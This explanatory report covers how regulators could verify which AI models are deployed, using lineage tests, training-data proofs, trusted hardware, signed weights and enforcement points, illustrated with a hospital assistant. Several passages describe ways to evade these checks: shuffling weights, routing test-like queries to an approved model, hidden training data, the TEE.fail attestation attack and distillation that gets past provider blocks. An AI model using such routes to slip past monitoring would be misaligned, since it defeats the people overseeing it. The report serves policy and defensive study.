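A *bill of materials* lists a product's parts. For the hospital's assistant, it would include the base model and its hash, the fine-tuning data, the safety filter, the records tool and the serving software, with a version for each. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for models and datasets. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a list of each device's software components.

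The list is only the firm's own account of its product. It makes recalls much faster, and a false entry gives an authority something definite to punish, but an inspector still has to verify the list. Hashes are enough to verify the parts that the firm left unchanged. If the entry for the model reads "fine-tuned from an approved base", the inspector needs a way to test whether the model was derived from that base.

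### Testing a model's ancestry

Training starts from random numbers, which leave a lasting pattern in the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to test whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of computing units in an arbitrary order. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but rarely rearranges them, so the 500th unit in a derived model usually still resembles the 500th unit in its parent more than any other. The simpler test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how well the two orders agree. Unrelated models should agree only by chance, so the researchers can calculate exactly how unlikely a given level of agreement would be if the models were unrelated.

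A trial of this method covered 21 models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and for every related pair the probability of a coincidence was too small for ordinary software to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. A model could therefore cross the EU's one-third threshold for modifications, and its ancestry would still be easy to prove.

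A dishonest firm could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that compares two parts of each unit that have to move together in any such shuffle. It detected every related pair they tried, even after they retrained one block of a model from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with chance.

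Both tests require the weights, which a firm or its supplier may refuse to hand over. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that only requires querying the product. Language models remember text from late in their training better than earlier text. If the hospital's assistant predicts the base model's later training documents better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from that model. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a result by coincidence was at most about one in 100 million.

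This method needs the base developer's record of the order in which it fed training data to the model. An authority could ask for a random sample of that record when a developer applies for approval. The method also works best if the product reports the probability it assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't.

Other outside tests make more mistakes. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, identified 146 of 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, an authority that compared 1,000 assistants with 50 banned models would make about 21 false accusations, even if none of the assistants were related to any of the banned models. A positive result should therefore lead to an inspection of the weights before any fine. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which proposes a test based on weights, warns that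 the test's scores alone don't prove where a model came from or that anyone did wrong. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to set the rate of false attributions in advance, but its experiments covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Deliberate evasion is a harder problem. *Stemma* (2026), another outside test, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect product to recognise or filter the test questions. A dishonest AI firm could send any question that looks like a test to an approved model and everything else to a cheaper one. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software that cheated emissions tests, for which, as McKernon and colleagues note, it was fined $4.3 billion.

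If there were a list of approved base models, a firm would have more reason to falsely claim that its system was built from one of them than to hide the model it was built from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests whether a method can reject false claims of direct descent. The table shows what an inspector could expect from the main checks in the hospital case.

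| What the health firm runs | Hash of the model file | Comparison of weights | Questions from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved model, unchanged | Matches | Shows a match | Usually shows a link |
| A compressed copy | No match | Shows descent | Usually shows a link |
| A version fine-tuned on clinical conversations | No match | Shows descent | Usually shows a link |
| The approved file plus a separate add-on | Base file matches | Shows descent | Usually shows a link |
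| A new model trained on the approved model's answers | No match | Shows no descent | Unreliable |
| A rented model | No file to check | Impossible without the provider's help | Possible, with more errors |

### Proving what a model learned from

A model's ancestry shows which base model it came from, but not what data its developer then trained it on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check a developer's account of that data. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved at regular points. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, so the verifier can test whether each saved copy does this for the documents the developer says it had just been trained on. The verifier also repeats a few short stretches of training to check that the resulting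 weights nearly match the saved ones.

A developer might try to invent a harmless dataset that appears to lead to the same model. To prevent this, the method derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document would then change the starting weights and the order, so the saved copies would no longer match the dataset.

The memory checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original training computation, but repeating stretches of training takes more and is much less certain to catch a small deception. Suppose an auditor divides a run into 100 stretches and repeats five at random. The chance of picking at least one to which the developer added secret data is 97% if half the stretches contain such data, but about 10% if only two do. An unusually large jump in the weights can show the auditor where to look, but a modest addition may not cause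 one.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss backdoors and that it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance. The second limitation is serious now that reinforcement learning can use about as much computing power as general training. Their main experiments used a model with only 124 million parameters. The developer would also have to trust the verifier with its most valuable secrets.

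Checking the health firm's fine-tuning would be far easier, because the authority could repeat it. Training a 400-billion-parameter model for three passes over 20,000 conversations takes about 78 chip-hours by the European Commission's formula, or around $160 at $2 per chip-hour. The authority would need the firm's permission, and probably the patients', to use the conversations.

Cryptographers hope to remove the need to share secrets by using *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as early prototypes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) still describes proving the full training of a large language model as requiring too much computation to be practical. Its method proves facts about the finished model instead. The developer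 first commits to a set of weights without revealing them, and only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer can't swap in a better-behaved model after seeing the questions.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the benchmarked operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. If each question needed its own proof, a test of 2,000 questions would take about three days on the same equipment. That might be acceptable for an audit, but the test would show only how the model behaved, not what its developer trained it on. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether its training data included a particular record.

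### Secure hardware

Attestation can show which model is answering a patient at a given moment. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the software in that area.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to link an audit to the model that people later use. The developer loads encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads its tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a record that joins the result to hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. When a patient uses the assistant, the hardware hashes the weights again and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. The process keeps both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions secret.

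The same approach could solve the problem that fine-tuning changes a model's hash. In the prototype, the hardware can compress a model and sign a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller copy. Schnabl and colleagues suggest extending this to fine-tuning. The health firm could then prove that its new weights came from the approved model and a stated set of conversations, although someone would still have to test whether the result was safe.

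The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an AI chip without these protections. If the hospital's assistant handled 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens a year, the annual bill would rise from $24 to $1,160, which the firm could easily afford. Speed is a bigger obstacle. A 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using AI chips with built-in protections to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one.

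Simpler forms of attestation are already in commercial use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones, lets a phone confirm that a server runs published software before sending it any data. But users have to trust the hardware maker, and a data centre's owner has plenty of time to attack its own machines. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory to extract the keys used to sign attestations.

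Even perfect attestation would leave most of the hospital's system unchecked. It could prove that the approved model and filter were running, but it would not show that the prescription database, which is outside the sealed area, was a week out of date.

### Chips that run only approved weights

An authority could go further and require AI chips to run only models it has signed. Each chip would hold the authority's public key and check the signature on a weights file before loading it. Games consoles already block unsigned software, but for AI chips this remains a proposal. The closest working example is the prototype from Schnabl and colleagues, which rejects unaudited weights only because its operator configured it to.

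Such a rule is hard to apply on general-purpose AI chips. A chip processes weights as ordinary numbers, so a firm could disguise a model as data for a weather simulation. Training changes the weights at every step, so the chip would need a separate mode for approved training, with its own checks on the data and the program. The health firm would also need a new signature each time it fine-tuned its assistant, and if the authority were slow to sign, patients could be left using a version with a known fault.

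People have broken the locks on many consoles, and a working attack on AI chips would be far more valuable. The rule would also not affect chips already sold. If the rule did work, whoever held the signing key could switch off a model everywhere, including downloaded copies, which would make an order like the one against Fable 5 much more powerful.

### Where a rule can bite

Detecting a violation helps only if the regulator can act on it. Models reach users through several kinds of business, some of which have already enforced rules on AI.

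| Enforcement point | What it could do | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run unapproved models or report large training runs | The US proposed reporting rules for foreign customers in 2024 but had not finalised them when the administration changed |
| App stores | Demand proof of approval before listing a product | Chinese stores have checked filing and registration since 2026 |
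| Public procurement | Buy only products built on approved models | China advises its government offices to do this |
| Liability protection | Reward firms that use approved models | Still a proposal for AI; Ohio has offered a similar defence for good cybersecurity since 2018 |
| Fines | Make violations unprofitable | Chinese authorities have threatened them; the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026 |
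| Withdrawal of approval | End lawful use of a model | The US order against Fable 5 had a similar effect |

App stores and large customers may achieve more than inspectors because they can check a product before anyone uses it. McKernon and colleagues suggest making these checks easier with digital certificates like those browsers use to confirm a website's identity. They also propose letting governments wait six to twelve months before enforcing the users' duty to check, so that businesses have time to learn about it.

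Fines work less well for small builders. Suppose the health firm has revenue of $1 million a year and could save $50,000 by skipping the light check. A fine of 3% of revenue would be only $30,000, so breaking the rule would pay even if the firm were certain to get caught. If the authority caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500,000, and few governments would take half a small firm's annual revenue for a missed check. If hospitals refuse to buy unapproved assistants, the firm could lose all its income, which is a much stronger incentive.

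Liability protection appeals most to firms with enough money to be worth suing, and may offer little benefit to a firm with few assets. Withdrawing approval is effective when customers rent a model, because the provider can stop serving it within hours. If customers have downloaded the weights, they are legally required to stop using the model once approval is withdrawn, but the authority still has to find out who is still using it.

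### Models that never leave the company

A developer that uses a new model only on its own computers doesn't need to sell it to hospitals or list it in an app store. A cloud provider might notice an unusually large training run, but the biggest developers increasingly control their own data centres.

The authority would therefore need access to developers' internal operations. It could require a developer to report every model above some level of computing power before using it internally, then compare those reports with the number of chips the developer has and the electricity they use. Attestation could record which weights each machine had loaded. Legally protected whistleblowers could reveal machines or projects missing from the records. Auditors inside the laboratories could do some of this checking, but they currently need the companies' consent.

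A developer could deposit a hash of each important version of a model during training, without handing over the weights. If a model later caused harm, investigators could check whether the developer had declared it. This would deter a company from falsifying its record of what it trained, but wouldn't prevent the harm.

### Open-weight models from abroad

A government has no power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no business in the country. It can order local websites to remove the files, but copies will remain elsewhere. It can still punish a domestic firm that sells a product built on those weights. The health firm would probably obey, because the government can locate it and it could lose its contract with the hospital.

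Lineage tests would help catch firms that rename a foreign model and present it as their own. For example, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2. The authority needs the suspected ancestor's weights to make such a comparison, and these are easy to get when the developer has published them.

An approved list could keep unapproved open models out of hospitals and banks, but not away from people who want to use them for hacking, because a criminal or a hostile state agency won't submit a product for inspection. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data could make these models less useful to such people, but only if the foreign developer agreed to do it.

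### Distillation

Distillation gets around most of these checks because it copies abilities without copying weights. A distilled model's hash matches nothing on the list, and a comparison of weights correctly finds it unrelated to the original. Zhu and colleagues deliberately define distilled models as independent, and *Training Leaves Traces* also separates them from true descendants. A rule that relied on these tests would therefore miss a firm that had copied much of what made a banned model dangerous.

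A model trained on an approved model's outputs may pick up its medical knowledge without learning to refuse dangerous requests, so it shouldn't inherit the approval. An authority could require firms to declare which models produced their training data, but it would struggle to prove that a declaration was false.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, extracting billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The agencies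 believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The advisory calls distillation in general a legitimate technique, but criticises the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, also reports that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a large Alibaba model. A regulator with an approved list would have to deal with many small, openly published projects like this, as well as secret campaigns.

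The main dispute is about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. The advisory calls it the core of their strategy, and an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The token totals alone can't resolve this, because billions of tokens would be a tiny part of a general training run, which can use more than ten trillion, but could be a large part of post-training.

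At least part of the advisory's timeline also looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and after the original releases of R1 and V3. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, or evidence they didn't publish.

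Beijing rejects the accusation that its companies behave unusually. According to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting on distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that, after the advisory, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

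NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use and share their findings with one another. Companies may still struggle to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model, a route Martindale describes as elusive. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which conflicts with an approval scheme. One warning sign is very heavy use from a new account, which could also describe the health firm on the day several hospitals start using its assistant. Patients might then get deliberately degraded answers from a model that examiners had approved based on its normal answers. An authority would probably have to ban secret changes for medical customers and make providers block or question suspicious accounts openly.

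### Could rival states check each other?

If the United States and China agreed on rules for AI, neither would take the other's word that it was following them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale development and deployment. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips or their data centres, and the other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a state that got past one would still risk being caught by another.

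A regulator could use sensors that estimate how much computing a data centre does from physical signals such as power use, and taps that record the traffic between chips. Inspectors could also re-run a sample of recorded work to check that it gives the result the operator reported. They might do this on sealed computers that both sides trust, so that neither sees the other's weights. Proofs like those of Liang and colleagues could eventually help with this too, but so far their published timings cover only models with up to 13 billion parameters.

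Rival governments could start with arrangements that need little new technology, such as declaring their large data centres, allowing visits and protecting whistleblowers. If both governments wanted these arrangements, they could perhaps begin within a year. Monitoring devices would take longer because each side would have to be satisfied that the other hadn't hidden a spying tool or a way to cheat in them.

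New chips would take longest. Designing and manufacturing a generation takes roughly two to three years, and the old chips would remain in use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips without the new feature would still provide half of it one year after all new chips included the feature, and an eighth after three years. A reasonable guess is therefore five or six years from agreement to fairly complete coverage, assuming the first design works. Baker and colleagues list many open problems, and nobody has tested a full system against a determined government.

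A shared list of approved models would make it easier to check what a data centre runs. If it may run only listed models, inspectors can use those models to regenerate a random sample of its recorded answers and look for any that don't match. If an unlisted model had produced 1% of the recorded answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Without a list, inspectors would have to judge whether each unfamiliar model was allowed, which is much harder than comparing outputs.

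But the sample covers only the work that the operator recorded. An operator with 100,000 chips in a data centre could secretly use 1% of them to carry out 10^25 operations in about eight months, enough for the EU to presume that a model poses systemic risk. To detect that, inspectors would need to account for the chips and their electricity, as they would under a limit on computing power. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

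A limit on computing power alone is therefore easier to verify than a list of approved models. Inspectors can count large, expensive machines without knowing what a model has learned, but to enforce a list they would have to identify the weights on each machine and decide whether every fine-tuned version is still acceptable. Small models are even harder to check because they can run on a handful of chips almost anywhere. The two states would also have to agree which models to approve, and they don't yet agree whether training on each other's models counts as theft.
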